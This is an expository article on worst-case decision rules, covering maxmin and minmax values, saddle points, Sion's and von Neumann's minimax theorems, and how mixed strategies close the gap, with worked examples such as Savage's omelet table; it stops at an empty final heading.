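# Maxmin and minmax in worst-case decisions: saddle points, gaps and randomization

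## Worst-case choice, and why the order of moves matters

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends partly on facts the chooser does not know. One of its best-known rules is to pick the option whose worst possible result is best. The rule is appealing largely because it needs no probabilities, and it has spread from statistics into economics, engineering and operations research. Two values measure what a person who follows it can achieve. The maxmin value is the most they can guarantee if they choose first and the worst case for that choice follows. The minmax value is the most they can guarantee if the unknown facts are fixed first, as unfavorably as possible, and they choose in response. (The spellings *maximin* and *minimax* are also common.) The two values come from the same payoffs and differ only in the order of moves. They are sometimes equal but often not, and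 the theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, at the start of modern game theory, gives conditions under which they are equal.

### Decision tables

A decision table sets out a problem of this kind. Each row is an option, each column is a state of the world, and each entry is the payoff the option yields if that state is the true one. The decision maker chooses the row but not the column. The states must cover every relevant possibility without overlapping, so that exactly one is true.

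A kitchen example by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, retell, has three options and two states. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Savage described the consequences in words, such as a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. These numbers rank them plausibly:

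| Option | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The problem is easy if the cook knows the odds. Luce and Raiffa imagine a farmer who knows that when five eggs are good, the sixth is rotten with probability 0.008. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 0.992 × 10 + 0.008 × 0 = 9.92 for the bowl, about 8.98 for the saucer and about 6.02 for throwing the egg away, so the farmer uses the bowl. Luce and Raiffa call this decision making under risk. Their other cook is a city boy with no experience of eggs, who has five white eggs and a sixth that is speckled brown and oddly large. He has no idea what to expect, so he faces decision making under uncertainty. Later writers often use the term ambiguity for this condition, in which the probabilities are unknown.

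### Wald's rule

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald developed what is now called Wald's rule for problems like the city boy's. The rule is to choose the row whose smallest payoff is largest. Luce and Raiffa call the smallest payoff in a row the option's security level, because the option cannot yield less. The security levels in the omelet table are 0, 7 and 6, so the rule selects the saucer, whereas the farmer chose the bowl. Wald's rule scores the bowl only by its one bad result, which the farmer could all but ignore because it was rare.

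Wald had statistics in mind. Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured units after testing a sample, without knowing what proportion of the batch is defective. The state is the true proportion. An option is a complete plan for how many units to test and which results lead to acceptance. Each entry in the table is a plan's expected loss for a given true proportion, including the cost of the tests. Wald thought it reasonable to minimize the largest such loss when no probability distribution over the states exists or the experimenter does not know it. He first outlined the approach in 1939, but the idea of keeping the largest error small is much older. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich traces it to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed it for adjusting land surveys and admitted that he knew no general way to carry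 it out.

### Nature as an opponent

By 1945 Wald had noticed that his problem had the form of a zero-sum game, a two-player game in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The decision maker picks a row, and an imagined opponent, nature, picks a column to make the decision maker's payoff low. Within the game, scoring each row by its worst case needs no separate justification, because an opponent who sees the chosen row will pick the column with that row's smallest entry.

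Nature in this sense is a device for expressing caution, not a claim that the world is hostile. Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, and argued only that an experimenter who does not know the state may reasonably behave as if it did. Sniedovich describes nature as uncertainty personified, or more exactly as the decision maker's perception of uncertainty. So "nature picks the worst state" means that the decision maker scores the option by its worst state. The phrase is still used because it makes the order of events easy to follow.

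The shorthand obscures an important difference between human rivals and states of the world. Luce and Raiffa point out that the cautious choice has a second justification against a human rival. A self-interested rival will probably pick the strategy that holds down the decision maker's payoff, and the cautious choice is a good reply to that strategy. States of the world have no interests, so this justification doesn't apply to them. In Luce and Raiffa's example, one option pays 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, and the other pays 1 in both. Wald's rule selects the sure 1, and would still select it if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. That choice is sensible against a conscious adversary, who would choose the first state, but critics say it is plainly the worse bet for someone who merely doesn't know the state.

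Sniedovich answers that the rule does what it was designed to do, and that the payoffs it forgoes are a kind of insurance premium. That seems right, but it leaves open when the insurance is worthwhile. Wald's rule is also only one of several candidates for choice under uncertainty. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared various criteria by the axioms they satisfy. People can disagree about when to be this cautious, but the question of how much caution can guarantee has an exact answer.

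### Two orders of moves

Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in state *s*. The two values are

$$\text{maxmin} = \max_a \min_s u(a,s), \qquad \text{minmax} = \min_s \max_a u(a,s).$$

The player who moves first performs the outer operation. In the maxmin value, the decision maker chooses *a*, and nature then picks the worst *s* for that *a*. In the minmax value, nature chooses *s*, and the decision maker then picks the best *a* for that *s*. Wald's rule computes the maxmin value. In *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, Sniedovich (2011) distinguishes Wald's model from classical game theory by the order of moves, because in Wald's model the decision maker plays first and nature's choice may depend on that move.

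A table with two options and two states is enough to pull the values apart. Call it Table B.

| Table B | Left | Right | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Column maximum | 3 | 2 | |

If the decision maker moves first, nature answers Top with Right, which gives the decision maker 0, and Bottom with Left, which gives them 1. They therefore choose Bottom, and the maxmin value is 1. If nature moves first, the decision maker answers Left with Top and gets 3, or answers Right with Bottom and gets 2. Nature therefore chooses Right, and the minmax value is 2. The gap is the minmax value minus the maxmin value, here 2 − 1 = 1.

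Even when there is no opponent, the gap measures how much a decision maker's guarantee would rise if they could observe the true state before choosing. In Table B, they would be sure of at least 2 with the observation and only 1 without it. In the omelet table, a cook who could see through the shell could count on 8, while the cook who uses the saucer can count on 7.

Moving second never hurts, and the proof takes a few lines. Pick any option *a* and any state *s*. The worst payoff of *a* is no greater than *u*(*a*, *s*), since *u*(*a*, *s*) is one of the payoffs in that row. And *u*(*a*, *s*) is no greater than the best payoff available in state *s*, since it is one of the payoffs in that column. So

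$$\min_{s'} u(a,s') \;\le\; u(a,s) \;\le\; \max_{a'} u(a',s).$$

The left end depends only on *a* and the right end only on *s*, and the inequality holds for every pair. If we choose the *a* that maximizes the left end and the *s* that minimizes the right end, the left end is the maxmin value and the right end is the minmax value, so maxmin ≤ minmax and the gap is never negative. In Table B, those choices are Bottom and Right, and the chain is 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 2. The argument also covers infinitely many options or states, with greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds in place of minima and maxima.

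In an ordinary zero-sum game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, so neither moves first. If maxmin and minmax differ, no pair of choices is stable. Suppose the decision maker in Table B intends to play Bottom. Nature guesses this and plays Left. The decision maker anticipates Left and switches to Top, so nature switches to Right, and the decision maker goes back to Bottom. Luce and Raiffa describe the same cycle in a table with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), whose maxmin value is 2 and minmax value 3. Wald made the general point that when the two values differ, at least one player can always do better by spying on the other's choice.

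### Costs instead of payoffs

Many problems are stated in terms of losses, where smaller is better, so max and min trade places. The decision maker minimizes over options and nature maximizes over states. Committing first yields $\min_a \max_s$ of the loss, and responding to a known state yields $\max_s \min_a$. The inequality above still holds, so the loss from committing first is at least as large as the loss from responding.

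Sniedovich has an example with five projects for protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The projects cost 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 million dollars, and the more expensive ones leave less damage to pay for. These are the total costs, project plus damage, under five scenarios:

| Level of protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
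| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The smallest of the largest costs is 12, so the cautious choice is full protection. In every scenario except the fifth, another project would have cost at most half as much, which illustrates the criticism that worst-case choice is too conservative. The order of moves makes no difference here, because the lowest costs in the five scenarios are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, and the largest of these is also 12. Knowing the scenario in advance would greatly reduce the cost in the mild scenarios but not in the worst one.

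Multiplying every entry by −1 turns a cost problem into a payoff problem with the same best choice, so the choice of form affects only the vocabulary. Wald worked with losses and called his solution minimax, while writers who work with payoffs call the same rule maximin. From here on, the decision maker maximizes payoffs unless a problem is explicitly about costs.

### Pure and mixed strategies

Every choice so far has been a pure strategy, a single option taken for certain. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The decision maker sets the probabilities, and a chance device uses them to select the option. A mixed strategy for nature is a probability distribution over the states. Wald called nature's optimal mixed strategy the least favourable distribution, the one hardest for the decision maker to do well against.

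When everyone uses pure strategies, Wald's rule depends only on the order of the payoffs, so replacing the cook's 10 with 1,000 would change nothing. The payoff of a mixture is an expected value, which also depends on how far apart the entries in the table are. Luce and Raiffa therefore take the entries to be utilities, numbers fitted to a person's preferences among gambles so that the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A person need not prefer the gamble with the higher expected sum of money.

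The values 1 and 2 for Table B are pure values, meaning that neither side randomizes. If the decision maker picks a row by tossing a suitably weighted coin, and nature knows the odds but not how the coin will land, the decision maker can guarantee an expected payoff of 1.5, more than either row guarantees alone.

Three questions follow. When are the two pure values equal, as they are in the protection problem but not in Table B? When they differ, how much of the gap does randomizing remove, and does it matter which side randomizes? What changes when each payoff is replaced by its ratio to the best payoff possible in that state, so that the payoff of 1 from Bottom under Left, where 3 was available, becomes one third?

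## Saddle points without randomization

The two pure values are equal exactly when the table contains a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Table B has no saddle point, so its cycle of guessing and switching never stops.

### The definition, and Table A

An option *a*\* and a state *s*\* form a saddle point if, for every option *a* and every state *s*,

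$$u(a,s^*) \;\le\; u(a^*,s^*) \;\le\; u(a^*,s).$$

The left inequality means that no option has a higher payoff than *a*\* in state *s*\*. The right inequality means that *a*\* does not have a lower payoff in any other state. So neither side gains by deviating alone. In a decision table, a saddle point is an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, with ties allowed. The name comes from a riding saddle, whose seat is the lowest point from front to back and the highest point from side to side.

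Table A has one.

| Table A | State 1 | State 2 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Column maximum | 2 | 6 | |

The larger row minimum and the smaller column maximum are both 2, so the maxmin and minmax values are equal and the gap is zero. The saddle point is option *a* in state 1. If the decision maker switches to *b*, the payoff falls to 1. If nature switches to state 2, the payoff stays at 2, so nature gains nothing.

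Option *a* in state 2 also gives the common value of 2, but it is not a saddle point, because the decision maker would switch to *b* and get 6.

A saddle point gives a short proof that no choice has a better guarantee than the cautious one. The decision maker can guarantee 2 by choosing row *a*, and cannot guarantee more because no option yields more than 2 in state 1 (column 1). Similarly, in the protection problem, every project costs at least 12 in the fifth scenario, so no project can guarantee a lower cost.

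Table B has no saddle point. The cycle described earlier passes through all four of its entries, so at each of them one side gains by moving. The omelet table has none either, since its maxmin value is 7 and its minmax value is 8.

Checking a proposed saddle point in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns takes 2(*n* − 1) comparisons, one with each other entry in its row and column. Finding a saddle point is harder, and the difficulty depends on ties. A strict saddle point does not tie with any other entry in its row or column, and a table has at most one. *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint* (Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds a strict saddle point, or establishes that none exists, in time proportional to *n*, so it reads only a tiny share of the entries in a large table. The paper also proves that if ties are possible, any method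 based on comparing entries needs time at least proportional to *n*², which is enough to read the whole table.

### When a saddle point exists

With infinitely many options or states, no choice need reach the least upper and greatest lower bounds that define the two values. An option reaches the maxmin value if its worst payoff equals that value. A state reaches the minmax value if the best payoff available in it equals that value. The exact condition is then:

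*A saddle point exists if and only if some option reaches the maxmin value, some state reaches the minmax value, and the two values are equal.*

The proof in Calder's *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) needs only the inequality maxmin ≤ minmax. Suppose first that (*a*\*, *s*\*) is a saddle point with payoff *v*. Option *a*\* yields at least *v* in every state, so the maxmin value is at least *v*. No option yields more than *v* in state *s*\*, so the minmax value is at most *v*. Hence minmax ≤ *v* ≤ maxmin. Since maxmin cannot exceed minmax, all three are equal, *a*\* reaches the maxmin value and *s*\* reaches the minmax value.

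For the other direction, suppose both values equal *v*, *a*\* is an option whose worst payoff is *v*, and *s*\* is a state whose best payoff is *v*. Then *u*(*a*\*, *s*\*) is at least *v*, because *a*\* never pays less, and at most *v*, because nothing pays more in *s*\*. So it is exactly *v*, and for every *a* and *s*

$$u(a,s^*) \;\le\; v = u(a^*,s^*) \;\le\; u(a^*,s),$$

which is the definition of a saddle point.

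The second half of the proof does not assume any connection between *a*\* and *s*\*, so any option that reaches the maxmin value forms a saddle point with any state that reaches the minmax value. Saddle points are therefore interchangeable, meaning that if (*a*₁, *s*₁) and (*a*₂, *s*₂) are saddle points, so are (*a*₁, *s*₂) and (*a*₂, *s*₁), and all four have the same payoff. For example, the table with rows (2, 3, 2), (1, 5, 0) and (2, 4, 2) has row minima 2, 0 and 2 and column maxima 2, 5 and 2. The first and third rows pair with the first and third columns to make four saddle points, each with payoff 2.

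Interchangeability is a special feature of zero-sum games. Two drivers approaching each other have two stable arrangements, both keeping left or both keeping right, but they crash if each follows a different one. In a zero-sum game with several saddle points, the decision maker doesn't need to know which one the other side has in mind.

### Equal values without a saddle point

A zero gap guarantees a saddle point only if some choice reaches the maxmin value and some state reaches the minmax value. Suppose the decision maker picks any number *x* of 0 or more and receives *x*/(1 + *x*), whatever the state. Choosing 9 yields 0.9 and choosing 99 yields 0.99. Every payoff is below 1, but the decision maker can get as close to 1 as they like, so the maxmin value is 1. The minmax value is also 1 because the state makes no difference. The gap is therefore zero, but no saddle point exists because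 a larger *x* always gives a higher payoff.

Little is lost in practice here, because a decision maker who will accept a shortfall of 0.01 can choose 99. But the example shows why some theorems in this field establish only that the two values are equal, while others also establish that a saddle point exists. In a finite table, the two values are equal exactly when a saddle point exists, because a finite list always has a largest and a smallest member.

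### Sion's theorem

Comparing row minima with column maxima shows whether a finite table has a saddle point, but it does not help when the options form a continuum, such as how much to spend or how high to build. The standard tool for such problems is a theorem from Sion (1958), *On General Minimax Theorems*. Its hypotheses concern the shapes of the two choice sets and of the payoff function.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. An interval and a solid disc are convex, but a ring and a set of two separate points are not. A set of numbers, or of points in ordinary space, is compact if it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both ends, but not if one is missing. The set of all numbers greater than or equal to 0 is not compact because it extends to infinity.

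To illustrate the shape conditions on the payoff, let *x* be the decision maker's option and *y* the state, each between −1 and 1, and let the payoff be *y*² − *x*². For a fixed *x*, the states that keep the payoff at or below any level it reaches form a single interval around 0. A payoff is quasiconvex in *y* if, for each *x*, the set of states that keep it at or below any given number is convex. Nature, which chooses the state to make the payoff low, then faces a single valley rather than several separate ones.

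A payoff is quasiconcave in *x* if the set of options that pay at least any given number is convex. The payoff −*x*² is quasiconcave because the options that pay at least a given number, if there are any, form a single interval. On [−1, 1], the payoff *x*² is not quasiconcave, because the options that pay at least ¼ form two separate intervals, from −1 to −½ and from ½ to 1.

Quasiconcavity is weaker than concavity. If a payoff is concave, an option halfway between two others has at least the average of their payoffs, whereas quasiconcavity requires only that it have at least the lower of the two. The function −√|*x*|, a sharp peak whose sides curve inward, is quasiconcave but not concave. Quasiconcavity suits pure strategies because only the order of the payoffs matters for them. An order-preserving change to the payoff scale can destroy concavity, but it does not affect quasiconcavity or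 any saddle point.

Semicontinuity limits the jumps that a payoff can make. If a payoff is upper semicontinuous, its value at a jump is no lower than the values it approaches from either side. If it is lower semicontinuous, its value at a jump is no higher than those values. Every continuous payoff is both upper and lower semicontinuous.

With these terms in place, the theorem is as follows. Let the set of options *X* and the set of states *Y* be nonempty convex sets, at least one of them compact. (They may lie in any linear topological space, a setting that includes ordinary space and many infinite-dimensional ones.) Suppose that for each state the payoff is quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous in the option, and that for each option it is quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in the state. Then the maxmin and minmax values are equal, with least upper and greatest lower bounds in place of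 maxima and minima where no choice reaches them.

If both sets are compact, semicontinuity also ensures that some option reaches the maxmin value and some state reaches the minmax value, so a saddle point exists. The payoff *y*² − *x*² meets every condition, and its saddle point is *x* = 0, *y* = 0, because moving *x* away from 0 lowers the payoff and moving *y* away from 0 raises it. For the payoff *x*/(1 + *x*), only one set is compact. The conditions for equality still hold, so the two values are equal, but no saddle point exists.

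Several authors proved similar theorems before Sion. Simons's survey *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* traces the quasiconcave and quasiconvex version to a 1937 paper by von Neumann, which covered jointly continuous payoffs on compact convex sets in Euclidean space. Nikaido (1954) kept these shape conditions but required continuity only in each variable separately. Sion relaxed this to semicontinuity, which unified two families of theorems that had relied on different methods of proof.

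### Why the theorem holds

Sion's proof used a theorem from topology about closed subsets of a simplex. Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) uses little more than the fact that a line segment is in one piece. A divisible version of Table B illustrates the idea.

Suppose a farmer can plant two crops. The season's wetness *y* runs from 0 (Left) to 1 (Right). A field of the first crop pays 3 − 3*y* and a field of the second pays 1 + *y*, which reproduces the rows of Table B at the two ends. The farmer may divide the field, with a fraction *t* under the first crop, and earns

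$$t(3-3y) + (1-t)(1+y).$$

Nature can limit the farmer to 1.5 by choosing *y* = ½, when both crops give 1.5. For any target below 1.5, such as 1.2, Komiya's argument shows that a single option beats the target in every season.

It begins by reducing the problem to finitely many options. A state is bad for an option if the option pays no more than the target in that state. The target is below the minmax value, so no state is bad for every option. When the set of states is compact, some finite list of options therefore has no bad state in common. For the farmer, two options are enough. The first crop is bad when *y* is 0.6 or more and the second when *y* is 0.2 or less, so no season is bad for both.

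The next step merges two such options into one. Suppose, for contradiction, that every division of the field between the two crops has some bad seasons. By quasiconcavity, a division does at least as well as the worse of the two crops, so any season that is bad for the division is bad for one of the crops. By quasiconvexity, the division's bad seasons form a single interval, so they lie entirely among the first crop's bad seasons or entirely among the second's. This assigns each division to one crop or the other. Planting only the first crop and planting only the second are assigned to different crops, so the assignment must switch somewhere between them. Semicontinuity rules out a switch, because a season that is bad for one division is at least nearly bad for the divisions next to it. Komiya uses a second target, slightly above the first, to make "nearly" precise. So some division has no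 bad seasons.

This holds in the farmer's example. When *t* is 0.1 or less, the farmer gets no more than the target in the driest seasons, and when *t* is 0.4 or more, the same happens in the wettest. When *t* is between 0.1 and 0.4, the farmer beats the target in every season. The same merger can be repeated for a list of any length. The target could have been any number below the minmax value, so the maxmin value cannot be smaller than the minmax value, and the two are equal. The farmer's saddle point is *t* = ¼ and *y* = ½, with a value of 1.5.

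### What fails without each hypothesis

Convexity of the set of options is the assumption whose role is easiest to see, because the argument moves along a segment between options. Suppose the farmer must plant the whole field with one crop, with everything else unchanged, so the seasons still form a compact interval and the payoffs are still linear. The first crop's worst payoff is 0 and the second's is 1, so the maxmin value is 1. The minmax value is still 1.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 because the farmer can no longer split the field between the crops. If the season must also be either fully dry or fully wet, the minmax value rises to 2 and the gap is 1, as in the original Table B. Calder gives a smaller case, in which the decision maker picks −1 or 1, nature picks any number from −1 to 1, and the payoff is the product. The maxmin value is −1 and the minmax value is 0.

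Whether options can be blended depends on the problem. A field or a budget can be split, but a firm choosing between two factory sites cannot build halfway between them and expect the average profit. Indivisible options can still be blended by choosing among them at random, and von Neumann's 1928 theorem relies on this.

Convex sets may not be enough for a saddle point if the payoff is not quasiconcave in the decision maker's choice. In an example from the textbook *Convex optimization* (2021), each side picks a number from 0 to 1, and the payoff is the square of the distance between them. If the decision maker, who wants the numbers far apart, moves first, nature picks the same number and the payoff is 0. If nature moves first, it picks ½, and the decision maker picks 0 or 1 and gets ¼. Quasiconcavity fails because, against ½, both 0 and 1 give ¼ but the midpoint between them gives 0.

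The same can happen on nature's side. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) uses a payoff that can be written as *s*⁴/4 − *s*²/2 + *xs*, with option *x* and state *s*. At *x* = 0 the payoff is lowest at *s* = −1 and *s* = 1, where it equals −¼. Any other *x* lowers the payoff at one of these two points, so the maxmin value is −¼. If nature moves first, its best choice is *s* = 0, the local maximum between them, and the minmax value is 0. Restricting *x* to [−1, 1] and *s* to [−2, 2] makes both sets compact and leaves both values unchanged, so the two minima alone cause the gap.

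Sion showed that the semicontinuity condition cannot be dropped either. In his example, options and states both range over the interval from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the option is below ½ and the state is 0, or if the option is ½ or more and the state is 1. Otherwise it is 1. For every option, one of the two end states gives a payoff of 0, so the maxmin value is 0. For every state, some option gives a payoff of 1, so the minmax value is 1. Both shape conditions hold, but semicontinuity fails at state 1, where options just below ½ have a payoff of 1 and ½ itself has a payoff of 0. The theorem requires the payoff at the jump to take the higher value.

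If neither set is compact, the maxmin and minmax values may not even be equal, as in some games with infinitely many options. Tuy (2004) shows in *Minimax Theorems Revisited* that, in ordinary space, compactness can be replaced by other conditions, for instance that very remote options do arbitrarily badly against some fixed finite list of states. Tuy also replaces the straight segment between two options with any continuous path along which the payoff behaves in the same way, so the set need not be convex.

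These conditions are all sufficient, but none is necessary. Let the payoff be *x*² − *y*², with both variables again between −1 and 1. The payoff has the wrong shape for both players, since it is convex in the decision maker's variable *x* and concave in nature's variable *y*. Yet every point where *x* and *y* are each −1 or 1 is a saddle point, with value 0. Some applied problems with payoffs that are not concave also have saddle points, such as the pricing problems in *Robust Product-line Pricing under Generalized Extreme Value Models* (Mai and Jaillet, 2019).

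### Saddle points in calculus

Calculus defines a saddle point differently, as a point where all the slopes are zero but the function has neither a local maximum nor a local minimum. By this definition, *y*² − *x*² and *x*² − *y*² both have a saddle point at the origin. In the game, saddle points depend on who controls which variable. When the decision maker controls *x*, the origin is a saddle point for *y*² − *x*² but not for *x*² − *y*², where any change in *x* from zero raises the payoff. The saddle points of the game with payoff *x*² − *y*² are the corners, where the slopes are not zero.

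A local saddle point, a pair from which neither side gains by a small deviation, lies between the two notions. For example, suppose the payoff is *y*² − *x*² + *x*⁴, with *x* between −2 and 2 and *y* between −1 and 1. The origin is a local saddle point with payoff 0, because the *x*⁴ term is negligible nearby. But at *x* = 2 the decision maker gets at least 12 whatever *y* is. A search that tried only small changes would stop at the origin and miss this guarantee.

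In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) discuss local saddle points because finding global ones is computationally intractable in general. They point out that local ones may not exist either. The payoff sin(*x* + *y*) has none, because a saddle point needs a peak in one variable and a valley in the other, and this function curves the same way in both wherever its slopes are zero. They also object that the definition of a local saddle point doesn't account for the order of moves, which matters when one side commits first.

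Zhang and colleagues show that every local saddle point is global if the payoff is concave in the decision maker's variable and convex in nature's, on convex sets. This holds because local maxima of concave functions and local minima of convex functions are global. Quasiconcavity is too weak, since a quasiconcave payoff can be constant over a region below its maximum, and a point inside that region is a local maximum but not a global one. In what follows, "saddle point" means a global saddle point.

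## How mixed strategies close the gap

The farmer who divides the field can guarantee 1.5, while the one who must plant a single crop can guarantee only 1. A firm choosing between two factory sites must also pick just one, but it can pick the first with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾. If it judges the plan by its expected payoff, the arithmetic is the same as for the divided field. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, randomizing of this kind always makes the maxmin and minmax values equal in a finite table.

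### From a list of options to a convex set

The two options in Table B, Top and Bottom, have nothing between them. If the decision maker plays Top with probability *p*, each *p* from 0 to 1 gives a mixed strategy, so the mixed strategies form a line segment with Top and Bottom at its ends. With three options, they form a triangle with the pure options at its corners, and more options give the same kind of shape in more dimensions. The set is compact, and it is convex because the average of two lists of probabilities is another list of probabilities. Nature's mixtures over the states form a set of the same kind.

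Mixing also simplifies the payoff. If nature plays Left with probability *q*, the expected payoff in Table B is the sum of the four entries, each multiplied by the chance that it comes up:

$$3pq + 0\,p(1-q) + 1\,(1-p)q + 2\,(1-p)(1-q) \;=\; 2 - 2p - q + 4pq.$$

The expected payoff is a straight line in *p* for fixed *q*, and in *q* for fixed *p*. The same is true of any payoff table, because an expected payoff is a weighted sum of the entries. A straight line is both concave and convex, so the payoff is concave in the maximizer's strategy and convex in the minimizer's. The conditions of Sion's theorem therefore hold, and a saddle point in mixed strategies exists.

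### Table B solved

Suppose the decision maker moves first and nature learns *p*. The expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* under Left and 2 − 2*p* under Right, and nature picks the smaller. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at *p* = ¼, which guarantees 1.5. A fair coin would give an expected payoff of 2 under Left but only 1 under Right, the same guarantee as Bottom alone.

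Suppose nature moves first and the decision maker learns *q*. Top then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and Bottom has *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = ½, where both are again 1.5. So the decision maker can guarantee 1.5, and nature can prevent them from guaranteeing more. This is the value of the game, and it lies between the pure maxmin of 1 and the pure minmax of 2.

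Nature's half-and-half mixture is the least favourable distribution for Table B. If the decision maker knew that Left had any other probability, they could expect more than 1.5 from one of the rows. Against the least favourable distribution, Top and Bottom each have an expected payoff of 1.5, so playing Top for certain does as well as the decision maker's mixture. But Top guarantees only 0, because nature could switch to Right. The mixture's only advantage is its higher guarantee, so a decision maker who was sure of nature's probabilities would not need it.

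The same method solves the omelet table. For a good and a rotten egg respectively, the payoffs are 10 and 0 for the bowl, 9 and 7 for the saucer, and 6 and 8 for throwing the egg away. If the cook tosses a fair coin to choose between the saucer and throwing the egg away, the expected payoff is 7.5 whether the egg is good or rotten. If the egg is good with probability ¼, the expected payoff is 7.5 for the saucer, 7.5 for throwing the egg away and 2.5 for the bowl. So the value is 7.5, between the pure maxmin of 7 and the pure minmax of 8, and the cook never uses the bowl. The probability of ¼ is the least favourable distribution, which depends only on the payoffs and is not an estimate of how often eggs are rotten.

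### Whose mixing moves which value

Allowing one side at a time to randomize in Table B separates the two effects.

| Who may randomize | Decision maker moves first | Nature moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 2 |
| Only the decision maker | 1.5 | 2 |
| Only nature | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both sides | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Randomizing affects the maxmin and minmax values only when the first mover does it. The decision maker moves first in the maxmin problem and can raise its value by mixing, while nature moves first in the minmax problem and can lower its value by mixing.

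The player who moves second gains nothing by randomizing, because an average always lies between its smallest and largest terms. Suppose the decision maker has announced a mixture whose expected payoffs in three states are 4, 6 and 9. Nature can hold the expected payoff to 4 by picking the first state, and no mixture of states can push it lower, since any mixture gives a weighted average of 4, 6 and 9. Likewise, when nature has announced its mixture, the decision maker can do no better than the best single row. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2023) uses this fact to reduce the second mover's problem from infinitely many mixtures to a finite list of rows or columns.

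A cautious person who commits first gains only from their own randomizing, and limiting nature to single states does not change the result. Nature's mixture is still useful for proving that the guarantee cannot be improved, and it can make a problem easier to solve. *Regret Bound for Multi-Armed Bandits with Discounting* studies a decision maker who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and wants to keep the worst-case shortfall small. For any fixed distribution over the unknown quantities, some rule that never randomizes is a best reply, and the paper finds it by standard methods for problems with known probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the smallest worst-case shortfall equals the best reply's shortfall under the least favourable distribution.

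### The theorem and a complete proof

Von Neumann's theorem, in the form that applies to tables, is as follows. Let a table have finitely many options and finitely many states, and let *P* and *Q* be the sets of mixed strategies for the decision maker and nature. Write *U*(*p*, *q*) for the expected payoff when they play *p* and *q*. Then

$$\max_{p\in P}\,\min_{q\in Q} U(p,q) \;=\; \min_{q\in Q}\,\max_{p\in P} U(p,q).$$

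Lynn Loomis published a short proof of the minimax theorem in 1946, as part of a slightly more general theorem about ratios of expected payoffs. Von Stengel thinks it should be a standard textbook proof. The proof uses only averages and the removal of one row or column at a time, without geometry or fixed points.

Let *v* be the left side and *w* the right side. Moving second never hurts, so *v* ≤ *w*, and it remains to show that they are equal. Let *p*\* be a mixture of rows that gives the decision maker an expected payoff of at least *v* against every column, and let *q*\* be a mixture of columns with which nature keeps the expected payoff of every row to at most *w*. These mixtures exist because the expected payoff is continuous and the sets of mixtures are compact.

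A table with one row and one column has a single entry, so *v* = *w*. For a larger table, assume that the theorem holds for every table with fewer rows and columns in total. There are three cases.

First, suppose every row has expected payoff exactly *w* against *q*\* and every column has expected payoff exactly *v* against *p*\*. When the players use *p*\* and *q*\*, the expected payoff is an average of the row payoffs, so it is *w*. It is also an average of the column payoffs, so it is *v*. Hence *v* = *w*.

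Second, suppose some row yields less than *w* against *q*\*. If we delete that row, at least one row remains, since the best row against *q*\* yields exactly *w*. By assumption, the smaller table has a value, *z*. The decision maker has lost an option, so *z* ≤ *v*.

It remains to show that *z* ≥ *w*. If *z* < *w*, nature has a mixture *r* that holds the payoff of every remaining row to *z* or less. Nature could play *r* with a small probability *ε* > 0 and *q*\* otherwise. Each remaining row's payoff is then at most (1 − *ε*)*w* + *εz*, which is less than *w*. The deleted row's payoff against *q*\* is already below *w*, and it stays below *w* if *ε* is small enough. So nature could hold every row below *w*, which contradicts the definition of *w* as the lowest payoff nature can enforce. Therefore *w* ≤ *z* ≤ *v* ≤ *w*, and all three are equal.

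Third, suppose *p*\* yields more than *v* in some column. Deleting that column leaves Nature with one fewer state, so the value *z* of the smaller table is at least *w*. If *z* were greater than *v*, the decision maker could blend a little of their best mixture for the smaller table into *p*\* and get more than *v* in every column, which contradicts the definition of *v*. So *w* ≤ *z* ≤ *v* ≤ *w*, which completes the proof.

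Table B is an example of the first case, since both rows and both columns have an expected payoff of 1.5 against the optimal mixtures. The omelet table is an example of the second. Against nature's best mixture, the bowl has an expected payoff of 2.5 and the other two rows have 7.5, and deleting the bowl leaves a two-row table with the same value.

### Computing the optimal mixture

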